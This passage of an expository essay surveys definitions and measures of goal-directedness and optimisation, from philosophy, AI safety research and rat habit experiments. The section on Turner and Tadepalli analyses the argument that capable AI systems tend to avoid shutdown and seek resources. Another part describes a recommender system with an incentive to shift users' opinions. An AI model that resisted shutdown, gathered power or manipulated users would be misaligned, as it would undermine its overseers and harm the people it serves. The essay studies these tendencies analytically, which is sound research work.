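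A marble in a bowl meets both requirements. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone flicks it. But hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal, and Nagel admitted that the two requirements cover nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble, because they allow purpose only in "active" behaviour, where the object supplies the energy for its own movement. The marble only releases energy that somebody gave it by lifting or flicking it. However, they also class a bird's soaring as passive, since the energy comes from the air. This criterion seems wrong, because it means a bird could have a purpose when it flaps back to its nest but not when it soars back.

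Nagel added a requirement that the variables governing the system be independent, so that any value of one could occur with any value of the others. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The engine corrects its speed only because of how its builders put it together, whereas the laws of nature seem enough to return the marble.

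Bedau considers and rejects several readings of this requirement. If a system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the temperature (which changes the band's length) vary independently. If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. The reading that best fits the Watt governor requires the system's own structure to create the link between disturbance and correction. But the marble in the bowl then qualifies again, because shattering the bowl breaks the link. Requiring the link to be complicated doesn't help, because a more complicated pendulum can always be built.

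According to Bedau, the marble's behaviour serves no goal because it is of no value to anyone or anything. If a creature had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would serve a goal. This account fits the way people talk about goals quite well, but it is little use for predicting what a system will do, because the marble rolls in exactly the same way in both cases.

### Goals that don't exist

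The 1943 definition also leaves out some clear cases of purpose. It requires the system to end up in some relation to another object or event, but people and animals often pursue things that aren't there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mouse-hole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but no mouse is sending it any signals, and it will never catch one there.

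One could reply that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out, so its goal depends on what it would do in other circumstances. This reply works less well for an alchemist who spends his life looking for the philosopher's stone. The stone does not exist in any real circumstances, so he has no tendency to end up with it.

Larry Wright proposed a rival account in the 1970s, on which a goal depends on why the behaviour is there. A system does something for the sake of a goal if two conditions hold:

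- The behaviour tends to bring the goal about.
- The behaviour occurs because it tends to bring the goal about.

The marble fails the second condition. It rolls because of gravity and the slope of the bowl, not because rolling takes it to the bottom. The cat passes, since cats wait at mouse-holes because waiting there tends to catch mice. The alchemist is still a problem, since nothing he does tends to produce the stone. Wright's defenders can say that he acts because he *believes* his work will produce it, but then they are relying on his mind and not just on the history of his behaviour.

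Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 to Wright's parallel account of functions, which explains what the parts of a system are for. In his example, gas leaks from a hose and knocks out a scientist whenever he tries to mend it. The leak continues because it knocks him out, but knocking him out isn't the leak's function.

On Wright's account, a program that makes a move because that move led to reward in training makes it for the sake of reward, even if the program is only a table of moves. When the price of onions rises, Becker's random shopper buys fewer, but not for the sake of anything. She buys fewer because she can afford fewer, not because buying fewer tends to bring anything about. The account therefore separates two systems that both respond to incentives, but it does so by their histories, which may be a poor guide to what they will do next.

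### Optimisation power in bits

None of these accounts measures how strongly a system pushes towards its goal. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure based on how improbable the result would otherwise have been. As Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one starts with all the possible outcomes and ranks them by the system's preferences. One then counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened:

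optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means the system hit a target half as large. If some outcomes are more likely than others, probabilities replace the counts.

Suppose that, without heating, a room is equally likely to be at any of the 32 whole-number temperatures from 0 to 31 degrees, and that temperatures nearer to 20 rank higher. If a thermostat brings the room to exactly 20, only one of the 32 outcomes is at least as good, so the thermostat scores 5 bits. If the room ends up at 21, three outcomes are at least as good (19, 20 and 21), so it scores about 3.4 bits.

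The score depends on the baseline. In a milder climate, where the unheated room would be from 16 to 23 degrees, the same thermostat holding the same 20 degrees scores only 3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows the baseline to be either what one expects without any action or what one expects from some default action, and these may differ. The score also does not depend on how hard the target was to find. A climber who walks up the only hill in a region scores the same as one who finds the tallest of a hundred peaks, if equally few places in each region are as high.

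A bigger difficulty is that one has to know the preferences. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if an observer decides afterwards that someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore requires the supposed preferences to shorten the description of what happens, even after counting the words needed to state them. He also excludes cases where a better description makes talk of optimisation unnecessary, such as a coin that can be described as always landing heads without mentioning preferences.

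Yudkowsky accepts that this last requirement depends on what the observer knows. A mind far more powerful than ours might predict people from the workings of their brains, without treating them as optimisers. Even we can state the thermostat's whole rule in one line, so it may fail this requirement however many bits it scores. The requirement is a reasonable rule for choosing how to describe a system, but a strange way to decide what the system is, because the verdict could change when the observer learns how it works.

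### Flint's optimising systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of arrangements (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't use preferences or try to separate an optimiser from the thing it optimises, so a team of builders and their bricks can be treated as one system. Its target set is every arrangement in which the finished house stands. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again in the morning.

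One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). If the program starts at 1 and subtracts a twentieth of the slope at each step, its estimates go to 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39, and settle at about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 0.5 while the program is running, the estimate climbs back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of tampering.

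The basin is smaller than Flint suggests in saying that the first guess can be any number. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program settles at −1.414, whose square is also 2. If they overwrite it with 10, the next estimate is −186, and the estimates then grow in magnitude without limit. Flint does stress that every basin has an edge, and describes a system that crosses that edge as dying.

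Systems can meet the definition to different degrees because some can absorb more disturbance than others, which Flint calls robustness. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if someone pushes it, so it counts as a weak optimising system. A fence across the slope would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence, so a system that includes the robot is more robust.

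The robot also makes the system easier to redirect. Changing a few of its memory cells could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead, and it would overcome obstacles just as well. No change that small would make the valley alone move the ball to the top. A tree is somewhere in between, because giving it a different target, such as leaves of another shape, would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

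### How small the target is

Flint's essay gives billiard balls as an example of something that isn't an optimising system. Nudging a moving ball changes where the balls come to rest, so they don't return to any particular arrangement. A reader suggested that the target could instead include every arrangement in which all the balls are still. The balls reach that target from almost any start and after almost any nudge, and Flint agreed that the table is an optimising system in this sense. Whether it qualifies therefore depends on which arrangements one counts as the target.

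The same reader asked about a dead leaf, which turns into soil whatever state it starts in. Flint replied that this target isn't small. The atoms of a leaf can form soil in vastly more ways than they can form a leaf, so the target includes nearly all possible arrangements. Physicists describe this kind of decay as an increase in entropy.

But entropy also increases when a ball comes to rest in a valley. The energy of its motion turns into heat, and there are far more ways to spread heat through the ball and the ground than to keep the ball rolling. The ball's target is small only if we describe the ball by its position and leave out the heat. If we describe a leaf only by its colour, then yellow is a small target for a leaf drying in the sun.

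Adding to a trivial system's description can also make it look powerful. Suppose a program sets one byte of memory to zero. The byte has 256 possible values and always ends up at the same one, so if zero is the preferred value, the program scores 8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. A program that clears a thousand bytes scores 8,000 bits, far more than the thermostat. Yudkowsky can exclude it because "it sets everything to zero" is a better description, but Flint's definition doesn't exclude systems on those grounds.

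The definition is too strict for other programs. To find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10, a program can derive the slope, 2x − 6, and solve for the x that makes it zero, which is 3. This is optimisation in the ordinary mathematical sense, but the program never has an estimate that moves towards 3. The computer's memory arguably moves from a state without the answer to a state with it, but if someone changes the 6 in the slope to an 8 before the last step, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects the mistake. Flint's definition describes one way of reaching an answer, and some optimisation problems can be solved without it.

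Another problem, raised in a review posted beneath Flint's essay, is that the definition puts AI in the same class as spreading bacteria and runaway global warming. The review suggests adding learning to the definition, since an agent can steer many worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This would exclude the ball and the leaf, but also the square-root program.

### The bottle cap

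The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan introduced the bottle cap in 2018 as an objection to another kind of definition. On this definition, a system optimises for an outcome if the outcome would be much less likely without the system, or with its parts scrambled. Without the cap, the water would probably spill or evaporate, so the cap would count as optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object.

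Yudkowsky's requirement about better descriptions handles this case, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" tells us all we need. Filan is uneasy about this reply because one can also predict a program's behaviour from its code, and some programs surely do optimise. He offers his own liver as a harder case. It is too complicated for a short description, and he would have less money without it, but it isn't optimising for his wealth.

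Flint replies that the bottle cap has no target smaller than its basin of attraction. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. As for the liver, Flint thinks it's a mistake to ask which part of a person does the optimising, like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

The reply about the cap seems to exclude too much. Suppose a robot guards a chess position but stops guarding it once anyone has moved a piece. Its target is also no smaller than its basin, if we look only at the pieces. To distinguish the robot from the cap, we have to include the threats. The robot blocks a hand that reaches for the board from the left or the right, while the cap does nothing to stop a hand that starts to unscrew it.

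*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the reverse case. Filan imagines playing the board game Go and choosing his moves carefully to win. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is obviously not trying to lose. So a system can optimise for an outcome that would be more likely without it. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here. It does for the game as a whole, which moves towards a win for Filan's side, but it doesn't settle whether Filan or Shin is responsible.

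Filan concludes from the bottle cap example that a definition of an optimiser should refer to what goes on inside the system, as definitions based on internal search do.

### Targets and incentives

A system can have a target without responding to incentives. An ordinary thermostat is goal-directed by the standards of Rosenblueth and colleagues, but the cost of heating has no effect on it. The thermostat is not an agent on Kenton and colleagues' causal account.

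Systems can also respond to incentives without having a target. Becker's shopper buys less of what becomes more expensive, but if a thief takes half of her shopping, the way she chooses does not tend to restore what she lost. The players in matching pennies respond to every change in their chances of winning and never settle into a stable state. Someone who always wants more money has no final state either, since any bank balance could be higher. Flint notices this and allows a continuous scale in place of a target set, which brings the definition closer to one based on an objective.

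A system with a target responds to incentives if changes in those incentives can move the target. In temporal-difference learning, for example, the rewards determine the values at which the predictions settle, so changing the rewards changes those values. Even a thermostat could respond to incentives if an engineer connected it to the electricity tariff, so that its target fell by a degree whenever the price doubled. The household would then use less heating when heating cost more, as an economist would expect of someone weighing warmth against money. The thermostat would still only compare a temperature with a number, and the engineer would have done any weighing.

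## Predicting behaviour from a goal, and changing the consequences

It wouldn't matter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that an engineer had done the thermostat's weighing. He holds that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and goals is a good way to predict what it does. He calls this method the intentional stance and contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts what a system does from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

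Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws predict its path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a computer that plays games. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the short description "it wants to win at Go" predicts much of its play. So the intentional stance can suit a system that only reacts, like the noughts-and-crosses program that looked up its moves in a table.

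### Agents and devices

Some utility function fits almost any behaviour, but Dennett's test is harder to pass, because the goal has to predict better than a plain description of what the system does. Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Each kind of description gives the observed behaviour some probability, averaged over all the rules or all the goals on offer. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

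P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of the probability each description gave to each of five paths, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

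| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon makes "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". The random path is classified as a device with 92% probability, but this means little because both descriptions predicted the path worse than giving each of the four moves an equal chance at every step, which would score 138.6.

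The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer considers. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for the green one. An agent that can change its goal scored 30.3 on this path, a device scored 64.5, and an agent that must keep the same goal scored 92.1. Whether the triangle counted as an agent therefore depended on whether the observer allowed its goal to change. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, which counted against classing the triangle that turned at walls as an agent.

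Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. It also depends on the observer's computing power. A complicated enough device could contain a program that works out what any given agent would do. An observer with unlimited computing power could always describe the system as such a device, so calling it an agent would shorten the description by at most the fixed length needed to describe that program. Describing a system by its goals is most useful to observers who lack the computing power to simulate its machinery.

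### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two labels with a score. They start from a candidate goal, written as a utility function U. For each level of success that is possible, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, so these are called maximum-entropy policies.) The resulting set of policies runs from hopeless to perfect pursuit of the goal, without any other assumptions about how the system behaves. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system than random guessing would:

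MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ is one of the maximum-entropy policies, D is a decision, o is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The maximum-entropy policy that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 would result in ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice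 between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

Becker's random shopper scores zero too. If we treat her decision as the percentage of her income to spend on onions, and every percentage is equally likely, no goal predicts her choice better than guessing does. Yet her average purchases are exactly those of a utility maximiser, so the score distinguishes two shoppers who have the same demand curve.

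A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted perfectly from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. Reflexes are a more serious complication, because a mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese without any thought of eating it scores as highly as one that plans to eat it.

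The goal that best predicts a policy's behaviour may also differ from the goal the policy was built to serve. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small simulated world where the aim is to reach a target without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows the walker off course. They enlarged the target from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger target is easier to hit and hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming. But when they used a program to search for the goal that predicted best, the score stayed high. The best policy takes the walker to the nearest part of the target, so it looks like a policy for reaching only those squares.

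Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about the world, leaving out the system's own actions. For the same reason, they say, measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes would be uninformative.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without choosing a goal in advance. They ask whether a policy is more likely to result from picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, or from picking a policy at random. In simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was how often a policy stays in the same state, since policies rated more goal-directed did this less. A system whose only goal is to stay where it is might therefore appear to have no goal.

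### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues object to predicting behaviour from goals for a different reason. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and so do exactly what something trying to stop the water would do. An observer who considers only what the rock actually does may think it has that aim. But the rock won't adjust if someone fits a wider pipe, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change it once it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

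Under one definition, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently and it could learn of this. Of all the definitions, this comes closest to making a response to incentives the mark of an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its own definition of agency on this wording.

The paper's main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese if it reaches the right square and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips left and the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for a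 mouse that heads left.

| p | q | Chance of cheese heading right | Chance of cheese heading left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The better direction changes if the cheese usually moves to the left, or if the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips. If both happen, right is better again. A mouse that tracks these changes is sensitive to the consequences of its actions.

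To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables from mechanism variables. The ordinary variables describe a single trial: which way the mouse heads, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how it gets its value. The mechanism for the mouse's heading is its policy, the mechanism for its position is p, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is q.

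Suppose the mouse does one trial a day and can learn only between trials. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't adapt. Putting the cheese on the left on nine days out of ten changes q, and a mouse that learns will end up heading left. An experimenter can find out which mechanisms affect the mouse's policy by changing one mechanism at a time and waiting for the mouse's behaviour to settle.

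Two further experiments show what the mouse is adapting for. First, the experimenter can give the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Second, the experimenter can carry the mouse to a random square whichever way it heads, so that its choice has no effect. If it still changes direction when q changes, it isn't doing so to get cheese. Psychologists run a related test on rats by making the food that a lever delivers less appealing.

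Cutting off the effects of a choice also shows why Becker's shopper doesn't count as an optimiser, even though she responds to prices. If someone threw her shopping away unopened every week, she would still buy fewer onions on average when their price rose. A utility maximiser who knew this would happen would have no reason to prefer one basket to another.

The same approach suggests an experiment on the root fungus. If researchers could arrange for the fungus to receive more carbon for its phosphorus on the rich side than on the poor side, a fungus that adapts to how much carbon it receives would reverse the flow. It would keep moving phosphorus in the same direction if it followed a fixed rule, such as moving phosphorus to wherever it is scarce.

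### When the policy counts as changed

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test on its own but passes when considered together with its designers. Similarly, most policies fail once they are frozen after training, but pass when considered together with the training process.

It is harder to say whether a policy has changed when it takes in more information. A mouse that sees the cheese and runs to it goes right on some days and left on others. One could say that its policy is always "go to the cheese" and so never changes. Or one could treat the cheese's position as part of how the world works, in which case its policy changes from "go right" to "go left" as the cheese moves.

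MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in Kenton and colleagues' account determines which variables are mechanisms. In their example of a mouse that sees the cheese, Kenton and colleagues' method finds no agent if the model has no mechanism variables, but finds one once someone labels some of the same variables as mechanisms. They also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, while their own score comes in degrees.

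These are good objections to treating the verdict as a plain fact about the mouse. They weaken the experiments behind it less, because an experimenter can say exactly what changed and whether the mouse adjusted. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score has the opposite weakness, because it describes behaviour only in situations where someone has observed the system. Two nearly identical policies can therefore get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places. They suggest that repeating the measurement after changing the surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to separate real goals from accidental ones.

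### How long adaptation may take

Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has settled, which strictly speaking would take infinitely many trials. They set no limit on how long this takes, so a mouse that adapts in a week and a species that adapts in a million years can both qualify.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt through evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system adapts by making changes on several timescales, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without each change.

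Whether a system adapts to changed consequences can depend on the timescale. When the petrol stations move in Alchian's story, the traffic leaving Chicago adapts within a day, but the travellers never do. A trained language model, by contrast, may itself adapt within a conversation, because users can teach it some things in a prompt even though the numbers in its network stay fixed after training. Calling a trained policy frozen therefore doesn't settle whether it can adapt.

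How quickly a system adapts also matters for predicting what it will do. If its usual route is blocked, a planner may find another at once, while a system that learns only from failure may need thousands of attempts. Both eventually adapt, but anyone who expected the slower system to behave like the planner would be wrong for most of the time it takes to learn.

### One agent or several

Many programs that learn from reward have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a simple program of this kind, they find two agents. The actor adapts to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic adapts to make its predictions match the actual reward, so neither aims at reward itself. But if an observer leaves the predictions out of the description, the method identifies a single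 agent that aims at reward.

Both descriptions are accurate, but mixing them causes mistakes. An observer might treat the critic as an agent and the actor as mere machinery. Because the critic's only objective is to predict accurately, the observer would conclude that the program doesn't act to affect its reward, which is false of the program as a whole. Kenton has said he expects agency to still be present under a coarser description, though he had no results to confirm this.

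The method can also merge systems that seem separate. If a person and a robot share a utility function, the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it.

A system's adaptation can come from a process outside it, such as the training of a recommendation system. Suppose developers worry that the system will change people's opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. They train it to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original tastes, hoping to remove any incentive to change those tastes. But developers usually build such models from data on how past users behaved. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the data and therefore the model would change, and training would produce different recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, when the model is interpreted as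 depending on user behaviour in this way, the system does influence people in a goal-directed way. Their conclusion depends on how the model was built, which a diagram of the finished system may not show.

### Adaptation without a single objective

A system can adapt to consequences without having one objective. One example is the person whose choices among an apple, a banana and a cherry formed a cycle, so that no ranking fitted them. When any two of these fruits are on separate plates, he reaches for the plate with the fruit he prefers in that pair. If the fruits are swapped, he reaches for the other plate, so his actions always change with their consequences.

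Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and what they value, but the proof assumes that every agent always makes its best possible response to everyone else. The person with the fruits violates this assumption. So the proof shows how to discover what optimisers are optimising, but not that everything that adapts is an optimiser. If some of the proof's assumptions don't hold, the method can also find decisions where there are none.

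Even when there is a single objective, what that objective is depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the last variable its choice affects, so under this method the mouse appears to value being on a particular square. It is similarly difficult to decide whether a mouse wants cheese or wants to stop being hungry, but in the case of the missing cheese, an experimenter can add the variable and rerun the tests.

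Broad adaptation may still tell us something about a system's internals. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies agents using causal models, reports a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a system needs a causal model to keep performing well when its surroundings shift. Such a model represents how the world works, which is different from representing a goal.

### Staying alive without maximising

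Kenton and colleagues ask what happens when the world changes and the system has to adapt. One can also keep the world fixed and change the target, as in Flint's example of altering a robot's memory. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use this idea to study the argument that capable AI systems will tend to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because these help with most goals. An earlier paper by Turner and others supported this argument for systems that choose the best possible policy. Turner and Tadepalli show the same tendency in systems that don't maximise anything.

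They begin with the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes have scores of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign those scores, and one can count how many of them lead each procedure to favour survival:

| How it chooses | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
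| Takes the highest score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the lowest score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among scores of 3 or more | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable from death to survival if one fixed swap of scores turns every assignment that favours death into one that favours survival. For the procedure that takes the highest score, swapping the ghost's score with either the apple's or the cherry's does this. Each assignment that favours death therefore leads to two that favour survival, and the two swaps never produce the same assignment, so at least twice as many assignments favour survival. In general, if there are n such swaps whose results never overlap, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes. The proof relies only on this counting and does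 not assume that the procedure picks the best outcome.

The procedure that ignores the scores and picks at random also counts as retargetable, because no assignment of scores makes it favour death. The formal term is therefore broader than it sounds, since changing the scores has no effect on how this procedure chooses. The procedure that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable.

A procedure's behaviour can depend more on what it scores than on whether it maximises. Turner and Tadepalli consider a character in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge who has five possible first moves, and suppose that he will die unless he climbs down a ladder. If a procedure scores the five moves and takes the highest, then for every setting that makes it choose the ladder, at least four make it choose another move, so the character usually dies. If a procedure scores the screens the game could eventually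 show, the character usually climbs down, because he can reach far more of them alive. The tendency to survive therefore depends on choosing by outcomes, though not necessarily on choosing the best outcome.

Learning programs also have to explore well enough for a change in rewards to change their behaviour. One well-known program explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, whatever its rewards. A program that can explore several rooms may stay in the first when the key there earns more than a sword elsewhere, and leave when the rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and so more likely to produce policies that keep their options open.

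These results count settings but don't measure how likely each one is. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and usually want particular behaviour. The counts also depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If getting the apple and getting the cherry were treated as a single outcome, "survives", a maximiser would favour survival under only half of the possible assignments.

For learning programs, Turner and Tadepalli use retargetability to describe the training process, whereas the tendency to keep options open is a property of the policy it produces. For most reward settings, a training process might teach Pac-Man to survive by always going right. If training then stopped and the ghost moved to the right, the policy would still send him right, into the ghost.

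## Animals that work for a reward they no longer want

A trained rat can make the same mistake as the policy that sends Pac-Man into the ghost. A rat that has pressed a lever for sugar pellets often enough may keep pressing after the pellets have come to disgust it. Psychologists call this a habit and contrast it with goal-directed action. Reward shapes both during learning, so watching a rat get better at pressing isn't enough to tell them apart.

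*Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* sets out the usual standard, under which an action is goal-directed if it depends on both how much the animal currently values the outcome and whether the action still causes it. Experimenters test for each dependence by changing the outcome's value or its causal link to the action and seeing whether the animal's behaviour changes too.

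### Spoiling the food

The devaluation test changes what the outcome is worth. It has three stages:

- A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
- With no chance to press, the rat comes to dislike that food. The experimenter either lets it eat its fill or follows the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
- The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

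Experimenters have to withhold the food in the last stage because tasting a disgusting pellet after pressing could teach the rat to press less, even if it had started with no idea what the lever produced. Without the food, the rat can rely only on having learned that pressing produced pellets and that pellets are disgusting. A rat that combines these facts presses less straight away. If the sight of the lever simply triggers the press, the rat keeps pressing until the lack of food weakens the response.

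*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* gives typical timings. On each of three days, rats received 40 free portions of the food and then an injection of either lithium chloride or harmless salt water. The test without food came a day later and lasted ten minutes. The day after that, pressing earned food again for 15 minutes, so that the experimenters could confirm that the rats given lithium chloride no longer wanted it.

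A rat that has been ill might press a lever less for reasons unrelated to the food it earns. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving hungry rats two foods, one that they earned by pressing and one that arrived whatever they did. They then used illness to make half the rats averse to the earned food and the other half averse to the free food. All the rats had therefore been ill and developed an aversion to one food, but those averse to the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The older theory that reward only strengthens a link between a situation and a response can't explain the difference, because such a link contains no information about food.

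A program that looks up its moves in a table could still pass some versions of the test. If it has trained both hungry and full, and its table has a separate entry for each condition, it will stop pressing the lever when full without using any information about what the lever delivers. Poisoning is a harder test because the rat has never pressed the lever while disliking that food, so no entry in the table covers the case.

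### Cutting the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation changes what the action does but not the food itself. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. Once the rat has learned to press, the experimenter starts delivering pellets with the same 5% chance in the seconds when it doesn't press. Food still follows presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A goal-directed rat then presses less, while a habitual one continues to press. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher version in which responding prevents the reward.

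This test can't exclude new learning as cleanly as devaluation can. The rat needs time under the new arrangement to learn about it, and a habit may weaken during that time too. Experimenters can at least withhold food during the final test, as they did in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways*. Rats learned to press a lever and to push a tilting device. The experimenters then weakened the link between one action and its outcome, and tested which of the two actions the rats chose.

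### How habits form in rats

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats with moderate training press less for a spoiled food, but rats with much more training keep pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes this result as the classic demonstration of habit.

Experimenters have produced both kinds of control in the same rats. The rats earned about 500 rewards of one kind from a lever in one chamber, and 50 of another kind from a lever in a second chamber. Before each test, they could eat as much as they liked of one reward for an hour. They pressed the less familiar lever fewer times after filling up on its reward than after filling up on the other. On the familiar lever, which reward they had eaten made no clear difference.

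The training schedule also affects whether an animal keeps working for a reward it no longer wants. On a ratio schedule, each press has some chance of producing a reward, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much. On an interval schedule, the first press after a certain time produces a reward, so pressing faster brings little extra. *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* describes mice trained on both schedules in different surroundings. After devaluation, healthy mice pressed less where they had learned on the ratio schedule but not where they had learned on the interval schedule. One explanation is that an animal on an interval schedule sees little connection between how hard it works and what it gets.

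Other results don't fit a simple progression from goal to habit. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of rats on an interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats trained for 8 days were sensitive to devaluation. The rats trained for two days can hardly have formed a habit, so failing the devaluation test doesn't always mean that an animal once had a goal and stopped consulting it. An animal can also pass the test on one measure and fail it on another. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing the lever after devaluation, but licked less and checked for food less.

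### Brain damage that removes one kind of control

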